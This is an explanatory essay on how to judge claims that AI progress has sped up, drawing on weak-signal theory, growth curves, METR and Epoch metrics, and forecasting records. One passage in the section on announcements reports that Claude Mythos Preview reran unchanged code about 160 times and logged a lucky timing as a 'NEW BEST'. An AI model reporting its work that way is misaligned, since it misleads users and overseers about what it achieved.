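# How to judge early claims that AI progress has changed pace

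## What weak signals and growth regimes are

A weak signal is an early, incomplete and ambiguous sign of a change that has not yet become an established trend. Possible weak signals appear all the time in artificial intelligence (AI). Within a few weeks, one company may release a model that beats expectations on a hard test, another may announce that AI now writes most of its code, and a university group may publish a training method that seems to work unusually well. These events can each be explained without a change in the pace of progress. When several seem to point the same way, a reader has to decide whether AI progress has moved to a different pattern of growth or the good news happened to arrive together.

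Strategy researchers have spent fifty years studying how organisations notice early signs of change, and their vocabulary helps with part of judging whether AI progress has changed pace. The rest is mathematical, because "a different pattern of growth" means very little until someone says which quantity is growing and on what scale.

### Ansoff's idea

The term "weak signal" comes from business strategy after the 1970s oil crisis. Igor Ansoff, a strategy scholar, wanted to know why the crisis had caught so many large companies unprepared. Ansoff (1975) pointed out in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* that most of these companies had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed earlier corporate crises on a lack of such systems, but that could not explain why the oil crisis surprised companies that had them.

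*Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen, 2010) quotes Ansoff's paradox: if a firm waits until its information is good enough for proper planning, crises will keep surprising it, but if it acts on vague information, it has too little detail to plan with. His solution was a graduated response, in which the firm commits more as it learns more.

Mankelwicz and Kitahara's *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals* summarises Ansoff's five levels of knowledge about a threat or opportunity. At level one, a manager only senses that it exists. At level two, the manager knows where it comes from. Level three adds the nature, size and timing of the impact, level four the possible responses, and level five the likely outcome. A signal is weak at levels one and two. "Something odd is going on with coding agents" would be level one, and "a new kind of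 training is behind it" would be level two. "Progress has doubled in speed since spring" is a level-three claim, and it is easy to make such a claim with only level-one evidence.

A trend, by contrast, is visible in existing data, with enough observations to draw a line and check how well it fits. *What is a weak signal?* (Dufva, 2019) therefore treats weak signals as a supplement to trend analysis. An outlier is a single observation far from the others, such as one model that scores well above the line. It may be a weak signal, but it may also be a scoring error or a model that its developer tuned to that test. Some weak signals don't appear as outliers, since a promising research direction may not have produced any data yet. Noise is variation with no lasting change behind it, such as a high score from a model that the test questions happened to suit.

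Writers on weak signals sometimes use "noise" to mean information that nobody has noticed yet. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, give the example of the iPhone's launch in 2007, when Steve Ballmer was head of Microsoft. The launch was noise to Ballmer until he watched a video of it. It then became a signal, which he dismissed because he thought the phone was too expensive and did not know about the subscription model that would spread it. For questions about data, the useful meaning of "noise" is the statistical one, random variation.

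The main complaint about weak signals is that researchers don't agree on what the term means. Van Veen and Ortt collected 152 papers and found that only 68 described a weak signal. The most popular description appeared five times. When they broke the descriptions into 30 keywords, 23 of the keywords appeared in a tenth of the descriptions or fewer. Holopainen and Toivonen (2012), in *Weak signals*, concede that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition, although they think later research has fixed much of this. Van Veen and Ortt propose measuring weakness as distance from what the observer already knows and believes. Weakness then depends on the observer. An engineer who watches training runs every day may find a claim routine that an outsider finds incredible, and the claim's distance from either person's expectations doesn't show whether it is true.

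Another popular definition, from the futures researcher Michel Godet, has a worse flaw because it describes a weak signal as a barely perceptible factor of change that *will* become a strong trend. By that definition, a sign that came to nothing was never a weak signal, so every past example came true. A definition has to leave the outcome open to be useful in advance. The word "signal" is also a little misleading. It is a metaphor from communications engineering, where there is a sender and a message to recover, but a burst of AI news may have no message behind it.

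### Why organisations miss them

An early sign is useful to an organisation only if people there notice it and act on it. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) describes Ansoff's three filters, which information must pass through before anyone acts on it. The surveillance filter is the set of methods an organisation uses to collect information. A team that tracks only coding benchmarks, for example, will miss a change that begins in mathematics. The mentality filter is the set of beliefs people use to interpret that information. An analyst who is certain that growth is steady will attribute every departure from the trend to chance, while one who expects an explosion will treat every departure as a real change. The power filter comes from people's interests, as managers tend to neglect or delay news of a change that would make them less important.

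In the spring of 2004 Ilmola and Kuusi tried to observe such filters in a global energy company. They described a filter by its width, meaning the variety of signals it lets through, and its depth, meaning how thoroughly people then argue about them. Of 170 invited managers and experts, 130 sent in a total of 342 signals. Some answered an open question about challenges to the company's strategy, and others answered a narrower one about new opportunities. The narrower question drew about 27% fewer signals, but the mix of topics hardly differed, so the study gave only weak support to the idea that open questions widen the filter.

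The next stage showed a larger contrast. Staff rated all the signals for relevance, and the researchers classed those with a low average rating and a lot of disagreement as weak signals. One group then used a web tool to write scenarios from them. Its descriptions covered 8.7 issues on average, and 40% of its ideas counted as radical. Another group, which worked through two successive workshops, averaged four issues per description and deleted the parts that did not fit. This evidence is thin, because it comes from one company and a handful of groups, one of which had its task changed partway through, and the study did not check which signals came true. But the mechanism is plausible, since discussion that aims at agreement tends to remove the items people disagree about, and this method looks for weak signals among those items. However, a wide filter also lets in more irrelevant material,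 as Ilmola and Kuusi acknowledge.

### Patterns of growth

A growth regime is a period in which a quantity grows with a stable form and rate. The easiest way to tell growth patterns apart is by doubling time, the time the quantity needs to double from its current value. In the formulas below, x is the quantity, t is time and the other letters are constants.

| Pattern | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
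| Linear | x = a + bt | x/b, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before |
| Exponential | x = A · 2^(t/T) | always T |
| Faster than exponential (one example) | log₂ x = a + bt + ct², with c above zero | roughly 1/(b + 2ct), which keeps shrinking |
| Hyperbolic (simplest case) | x = K/(s − t) | half of the time left before date s |
| Logistic | x = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | about 0.69/r at first, then longer and longer |

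Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, exponential growth is a straight line and faster-than-exponential growth curves upward.

Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of faster-than-exponential growth. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit before a finite date s, when the formula reaches infinity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so even a hyperbolic curve that fits the past perfectly must fail at some point before s, and the formula doesn't show when.

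The logistic curve has a ceiling, L. Far below the ceiling, it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Its doubling time is only 17% longer at a tenth of L than at the start, and nearly 60% longer at a quarter of L. The curve reaches half of L at date m, and from then on it cannot double again.

These patterns diverge slowly at first. Suppose that AI can do one-hour tasks today and that the next doubling will take six months. If the doubling time stays at six months, AI will do four-hour tasks in a year and 64-hour tasks in three years. If instead each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (a gentler version of hyperbolic growth), AI will do 4.3-hour tasks in a year and tasks of about 415 hours in three years, and the formula reaches infinity after five years. The gap is more than sixfold after three years, but after one year it is far smaller than the error in any existing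 measurement. This helps explain why researchers disagree about which curve fits AI progress best.

### Jump, new slope or rising slope

People use the word "acceleration" for three different events. To see how they differ, suppose a quantity has been doubling every six months. On a logarithmic scale, its past values lie on the straight line log x = a + bt.

In a one-off jump, the line shifts upward at some date and continues with its old slope. The formula becomes log x = a + bt + d, where d is the size of the jump in log x. If the quantity jumps by a factor of four and still doubles every six months, every later milestone arrives exactly one year early.

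In a lasting change of slope, the line bends once, at a date τ that statisticians call a change point, and then follows a new straight line: log x = a + bt + g(t − τ). If the doubling time falls from six months to three, the slope ratio (the new rate of progress divided by the old one) is two. After a year at the new rate, the quantity has grown 16-fold instead of fourfold, and its lead over the old line keeps widening. Growth is exponential in both regimes.

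When the slope keeps rising, the trend curves upward instead of settling on a new straight line. The doubling time keeps falling, say from six months to five and then to four, as in log x = a + bt + ct². Only this pattern is faster-than-exponential growth and would support claims of a runaway process.

A single model that lands far above the old trend line could be a one-time jump, the start of a steeper line, or the start of ever-faster growth. Later releases show which it was, depending on whether they run parallel to the old line, pull away from it at a steady rate, or pull away ever faster. Real cases may not fit these patterns neatly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, tested its method for detecting accelerations on the simple case of a single break, and notes that real accelerations might be more continuous. Similarly, a disappointing release can be a one-off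 setback, the start of a lower but stable slope, or the first sign of a logistic curve flattening toward its ceiling.

### How the time horizon works

All of this assumes there is a quantity to plot, but AI capability has no natural unit. Much of the debate about pace relies on two attempts to define one.

METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's capability by the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took a person a few seconds. A mid-length task, working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a program to do it, took 56 minutes.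 One of the long tasks, making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster, took eight hours.

METR first times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow worker distorts less than an ordinary average. If there is no usable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR records every run as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the model takes.

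The next step is a logistic regression, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to a number. For each model it finds the two values h and β that best match the record of successes and failures in this equation:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

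Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6 with logarithms to base 2. A model with that β and a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would therefore fail some tasks that take less than an hour and complete some that take longer.

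Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. For models from 2019 to early 2025, the line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. Release dates enter only at this last step. The exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding, not a consequence of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR last added a model to the plot in May 2026.

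### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI produces a single number in a different way, by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) of different difficulty into one long scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Any one benchmark is informative only for a short time, because very weak models all score near zero on it and very strong ones all score near 100%, which is called saturation.

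The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. In its two-parameter form, a person with ability θ has a σ(a(θ − b)) chance of answering a question correctly, where σ is the same function as before. Each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, which measures how sharply the question separates people just below that difficulty from people just above it. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is again one half.

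*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exam-takers with AI models and the questions with whole benchmarks, so that the formula predicts a model's percentage score. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 4, the formula predicts a score of 17% for GPT-4, whose capability the paper estimates at 1.60, and 93% for GPT-5, estimated at 2.65.

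None of these numbers is known in advance, so Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced the scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because the common scale depends on models sharing benchmarks. Even if an old model and a new one were never tested on the same benchmark, they can be compared through a chain of models in between.

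Predicted scores stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are shrunk to match. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fix them by assigning one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and the public index then rescales the result. It therefore makes no sense to say that one model's ECI is "twice" another's, or to ask for the ECI's doubling time. The index can be used to compare rates, such as points gained per year before and after some date. The time horizon, by contrast, has units anyone can understand but covers only one family of tasks.

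### Straight on one scale, curved on another

Because the two yardsticks have different scales, the same progress can look different on each. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores, C, with METR's horizons and found a fairly tight relationship:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, so a gap of 1.05 points in capability score corresponds to a 48-fold gap in horizon. In their data, frontier capability rose linearly by about 0.55 points a year. According to the formula, the horizon therefore grows about 7.6-fold each year, doubling roughly every four months. Linear growth in the capability score and exponential growth in the horizon describe the same progress, and neither is evidence of a slowdown or an acceleration. A real change in pace would show on both scales. An acceleration,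 for example, would mean more points per year and a shorter doubling time.

Raw benchmark scores further distort the apparent pace of progress. Suppose the imaginary benchmark again has difficulty 2.0 and slope 4, and capability rises by a steady 0.55 points a year. When the best model has a capability of 1.0, it scores about 2%, and the score rises by around 4 percentage points a year. At a capability of 2.0, the score rises by 55 points a year. At 3.0, with the score near 98%, it rises by only 4 again. Anyone who watched only this benchmark would report a long stagnation, a sudden breakthrough and then a plateau, although capability rose at the same pace throughout.

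The time horizon can have bends of this kind too, even on a logarithmic plot. METR's regression assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their model predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. In their model, difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's plot. AI models that improve at a constant rate would move quickly through the flat stretch and then appear to slow down.

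Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their model also gives each AI an ability score that isn't converted into hours, and after rescaling, these scores nearly match METR's original horizons. METR's straight line may therefore be a better record of ability than of hours. The suite's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and longer ones may not get harder at the same rate. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises with task length, the plot will bend upward there without any change in how fast AI is improving.

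## How earlier claims of faster progress turned out

To judge whether the latest AI results mark a change of pace, it helps to know how often technologies change pace. This base rate is the starting estimate for a new case. If changes come every few years, two or three surprising results are enough to make one likely, but if they come once in a century, the same results are more likely to be luck or a quirk of measurement.

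### How often technology trends jump

The most direct attempt at a count is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The researchers measured each jump in years by extending the old rate of progress from the last record and working out how early the new one had arrived. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and grows by two units a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the invention counts as a 95-year jump. AI Impacts counted every jump of more than ten years and labelled those of more than 100 years "large". The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged by eye that the old trend was clear enough for the new point to fall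 plainly outside it.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump worth more than ten years of progress, and 15 had at least one large jump. Many of these trends had sparse or erratic data, and only 12 had a large jump that was also robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps. One was the first atomic bomb, which was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, weight for weight. Over about a thousand years before that, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength.

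These figures probably overstate how often trends jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions, many from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, where people tend to think of famously disruptive inventions. The group therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, large robust jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of a trend and made up 1.4% of new data points.

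Fame was a poor guide to which advances caused sudden jumps in progress. Penicillin caused no such jump in the trend for syphilis deaths in the United States. Neither of the two AI trends, chess program ratings and image recognition around AlexNet, had a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. However, the comparison for AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the deep learning boom, used only two years of earlier data.

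A hundred-year jump is also far larger than anything at issue in AI today. If progress doubled in speed tomorrow, it would take ten years to get ten years ahead of its old trend, so a count of jumps could miss the change entirely. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of the same project, is the better source on changes of slope. Grace saw a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. Airspeed records, for example, rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

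In 14 of those 15 trends, at least one change of rate coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump may therefore be a sign of further fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. It does need checking, because the study found 88 jumps in just 20 trends. Most jumps could have had no change of rate after them, even if nearly every change of rate began with a jump.

Some jumps also come from the way people keep records. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so that progress didn't count towards the record for the fastest crossing. The first non-stop flight roughly quadrupled the record speed. Scores on benchmarks that give credit only for finished tasks can jump for the same reason.

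The size of a jump also depends on the assumed growth pattern. The SS Great Eastern, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But a hyperbolic curve fitted the earlier data better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The same curve implied that ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s, but apparently no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

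### How far a steady trend can stray

The opposite error is to mistake ordinary variation around a trend for a break in the trend. To avoid this, a forecaster has to know how large that variation usually is.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six simple formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. For each technology, they picked a past date, fitted a formula to the data before it and compared the formula's forecast with later costs. The formulas included a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles.

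Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Their predictions are almost the same because production tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also gives Wright's law only a slight lead, and reports that when one law misses, the other usually misses in the same direction. The choice between them matters less than the technology, since forecast errors in Nagy and colleagues' data varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

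The formula that combined Moore's law and Wright's law did much worse than the rest. It matched past data well but made large and inconsistent errors in its forecasts. It had overfit, meaning that its extra flexibility let it follow chance variation in the data. Anyone who adds a term to a growth curve to capture a recent acceleration runs the same risk.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

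y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + noise

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and the noise is a random shock with standard deviation σ. (They write K for σ.) In a random walk, the gain from a lucky year stays and the next year's change starts from the new level, whereas in a straight line with scatter around it, a lucky year has no effect on later ones.

The simplest forecast takes the average change over the past m years and continues at that rate from today's value for τ years. The variance of its error is:

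σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Each of the τ future years adds its own shock, which gives the first term, τσ². The second term arises because the forecaster doesn't know the true drift and estimates it by averaging m noisy changes. That average has a variance of σ²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the variance by τ².

Farmer and Lafond estimate that the natural logarithm of solar panel prices fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.15. An analyst who had five past yearly changes, also averaging a fall of 0.10, would forecast a 39% fall in price over the next five years. The variance of the forecast error, in log terms, is 0.15² × (5 + 25/5) = 0.225, so its standard deviation is about 0.47. The range within two standard deviations of the forecast, which should contain the outcome about 95% of the time, runs from a 77% fall to a 57% rise.

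The rate of progress is just as uncertain. An error of 0.47 over five years is 0.095 a year, almost as much as the average yearly fall in prices. Even if the underlying process doesn't change, there is about a one-in-seven chance that prices will fall at least twice as fast over the next five years as they did over the last five. That slope ratio of two or more would look like a dramatic acceleration.

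The logarithm of transistor prices fell by 0.50 a year with σ at 0.24, and that slope would double by chance less than once in a thousand tries. A slope ratio of two is therefore strong evidence of a new regime in transistors but weak evidence of one in solar panels. Interpreting a slope ratio requires knowing how noisy the series was beforehand.

Farmer and Lafond tested the simple formula on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts. The errors grew with τ at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula predicted throughout. The main reason appears to be that good years tend to follow good years. This larger error raises the chance of a spurious doubling to nearly one in four for solar panels and about one in a hundred for transistors.

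Farmer and Lafond's data included several real breaks in trend, which also added to the forecast errors, but they concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make trends useless for forecasting. Simple forecasts also did not err consistently in one direction. At long horizons, costs in their sample fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though the difference was not statistically clear for forecasts of up to 11 years. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and formulas predicted.

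### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made a well-known claim of faster growth in AI itself. It reported that the computation, or compute, used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold.

The chart behind this claim, titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, ran from the 2012 image-recognition network to DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and for which enough detail had been published to estimate it. Where possible, its researchers counted the arithmetic operations in a training run. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips did a third of the work they could. The two methods agreed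 to within about 10% for AlexNet.

OpenAI aimed for compute estimates that were right within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough. If the estimates had been wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions at the two ends of the chart, the doubling time would still have been only about four months. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, so it was explicitly claiming that the pace of growth had changed.

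Training compute did begin growing faster, but the 3.4-month doubling did not last. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Had the 3.4-month doubling continued, it would have needed around 500 times as much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's longer dataset, which starts in 2010 and covers more kinds of model, shows growth of 4.4-fold a year, or a doubling about every five and a half months.

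The difference between doubling times of 3.4 and 5.2 months becomes large over five years. Compute grows by a factor of about 200,000 at the faster rate and about 3,000 at the slower one.

Part of the early steepness probably came from where the chart ended. AlphaGo Zero used so much compute that the field took years to clearly exceed it, and a trend line that ends at an exceptionally high point will be too steep. Some of the growth was also a one-time catch-up. Until 2014, most of OpenAI's selected results used between one and eight graphics chips. By 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100, and new methods and specialised chips then allowed still bigger runs. Researchers can move from a handful of chips to hundreds without straining a large company's budget, but the next few increases by the same factor are much more expensive.

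OpenAI wrote at the time that cost would eventually limit the trend, although it thought several more years of growth at that rate were possible. Two months later, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Rough arithmetic supports the warning. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. Even if each dollar bought 49% more chip performance every year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2023, the hardware bill would grow almost eightfold a year. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy. Starting from $5 million, the bill would after six years pass $1 trillion, which was OpenAI's figure for the whole world's annual hardware budget.

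The slower rate may not last either. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and frontier developers are on course to reach that length around 2027. Developers could make up for the lost growth by using more chips at once.

OpenAI was therefore right that the pace had changed, but it misjudged the new rate. Training compute still doubles four to five times as fast as it did before 2012. A sceptic who dismissed the 2018 chart and went back to assuming that compute doubles every two years would have been further off than OpenAI.

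### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, unlike the usual cautionary tales of too much optimism, such as the promises of driverless cars. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. He also scored his own forecasts, including some he made as a member of a forecasting panel.

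| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
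| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. It covered problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. Less than two years later, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

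Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted for six months ahead arrived after six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misread the S-shaped path of benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%.

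An influential 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra projected the growth of compute to estimate when AI would match human abilities. Her central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says she got most of the premises right, including the importance of scale, but that her date was about twenty years too late.

Todd scored the forecasts informally, and several were his own, so his results cannot establish that forecasters always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results and found a closer match. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%.

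Some forecasts were also too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an unusually rapid path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that its measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

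### A starting estimate

OpenAI and Todd both made their errors when projecting a trend that had become steeper, with only a few years or months of data on the new slope. OpenAI based its projection entirely on the new slope, while Todd gave the old one about half the weight.

Forecasting the midpoint between the old rate and the newly claimed one would have worked well for compute. Before 2012 compute doubled 0.5 times a year, and OpenAI measured 3.5 doublings a year. The midpoint is two, close to the 2.3 that Epoch AI now estimates. For capabilities, the same method would have given too low a forecast. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, first appeared. For models without this ability, the figure is 6 points a year. A forecast at the midpoint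 of 10 would have fallen another 4 points behind each year.

Two cases are too few to settle how much weight an early claim deserves, but they suggest making two estimates. The first is the chance that the pace has really changed. In most technologies, a lasting change seems to come once in several decades or less often, even in a sample that AI Impacts chose for its jumps. AI looks less stable, with one change in pace in compute around 2012 and another in capabilities in 2024. Two changes in fifteen years would mean a chance of about 13% in any given year, but that is too high as a starting estimate, since these two series are famous because their pace changed. A few percent a year is reasonable before looking at the evidence for a particular claim.

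The other thing to estimate is how much of the measured change will last if it is real. People tend to notice a trend just after a period of unusually fast progress, so the first measurement of a new slope is more likely to be too steep than too shallow. This justifies discounting the new slope somewhat, but not assuming a return to the old trend.

The size of the discount should also depend on what is growing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published one analyst's study of a Metaculus forecasting tournament. The analyst's personal view was that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute. The same split may now be appearing between benchmarks and everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real tasks are messier than test questions, and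 that the length of real task AI can handle is growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. A forecaster who raises every estimate because of Todd's table would therefore predict benchmark results more accurately than progress on office work over the next year.

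## What announcements and new research directions show

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress has changed pace in the past two or three years, which fits a base rate of a few percent a year. A large AI company then announces that AI now writes most of its code. The announcement should raise the reader's estimate only if the company was more likely to make it with a change of pace than without one.

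### How much one announcement is worth

Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio applies to odds rather than percentages:

odds after the news = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the chance of a change of pace was 10% before the announcement, or odds of 1 to 9. If the company would make the announcement with 90% probability after a change of pace and 60% probability without one, the announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5. The new odds are 1.5 to 9, or a chance of about 14%. The 60% is high because the company has products to sell and investors to impress, and because coding tools would have kept improving at the old pace.

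A motive to exaggerate makes an announcement less informative, but it doesn't make it evidence of the opposite. If the company would have said the same thing whether or not progress had changed pace, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate shouldn't change. In Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, so treating every boast as a sign of trouble would have worked badly.

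Actions that require a company to give something up tend to have higher ratios. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A company with an ordinary new model would have less reason to give up the revenue. However, restricting access can be good publicity, and the decision is stronger evidence about hacking ability than about the general pace of progress.

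Companies and researchers also choose which results to publish. Suppose twenty groups test ideas that don't work, and each has a 5% chance of getting a result that looks like a breakthrough. The chance that at least one group gets such a result is 64%, and only the groups that get one will announce it.

For example, Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After it had finished optimising, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. It then logged a time of 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST", although it had noted a typical time of about 7.58. The record was about two standard deviations better than usual. If the variation follows a normal distribution, 160 runs will include at least one that fast about 97% of the time. Anyone who saw only the record would think the code had become 1.4% faster when it hadn't changed.

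### Five signals or one

Suppose five pieces of news arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 32. The odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, and the 10% estimate becomes 78%.

If instead one company issued a press release and four news outlets repeated it, only the press release counts as evidence. Once it was out, the four articles would have appeared whether or not the pace had changed, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds rise only to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. If the five reports come from two separate observations, the probability is 31%.

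Reports that don't quote each other can still share a cause. If a popular benchmark's questions leak onto the internet, several companies may honestly report record scores in the same month. A reader therefore has to trace each report to the observation behind it and ask whether something other than faster progress could explain all the observations.

The amount of coverage is a bad guide to how much is happening. *System Implementation for the Detection of Weak Signals of the Future* (Griol-Barres, Milla and Millet) gives the example of the clothing chain H&M, which sold old clothes as "vintage" at the price of new ones. Only 1% of its stores did this, but a newspaper marketing campaign made the practice look like a trend.

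In *Straws That Tell the Wind*, van Veen (2020) asked thirteen top managers about signals they had read correctly and signals they had missed. The managers recommended consulting a wide range of distinct sources and waiting to interpret a signal until they had heard several viewpoints. Their memories of their own decisions are weak evidence that this advice works, but the arithmetic supports it.

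### How researchers look for new fields

Research directions raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a single result can lead to hundreds of papers. Researchers have built many tools to search this literature for new fields, and they first had to decide what counts as a new field.

Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, compared the definitions in 12 studies and arrived at five attributes:

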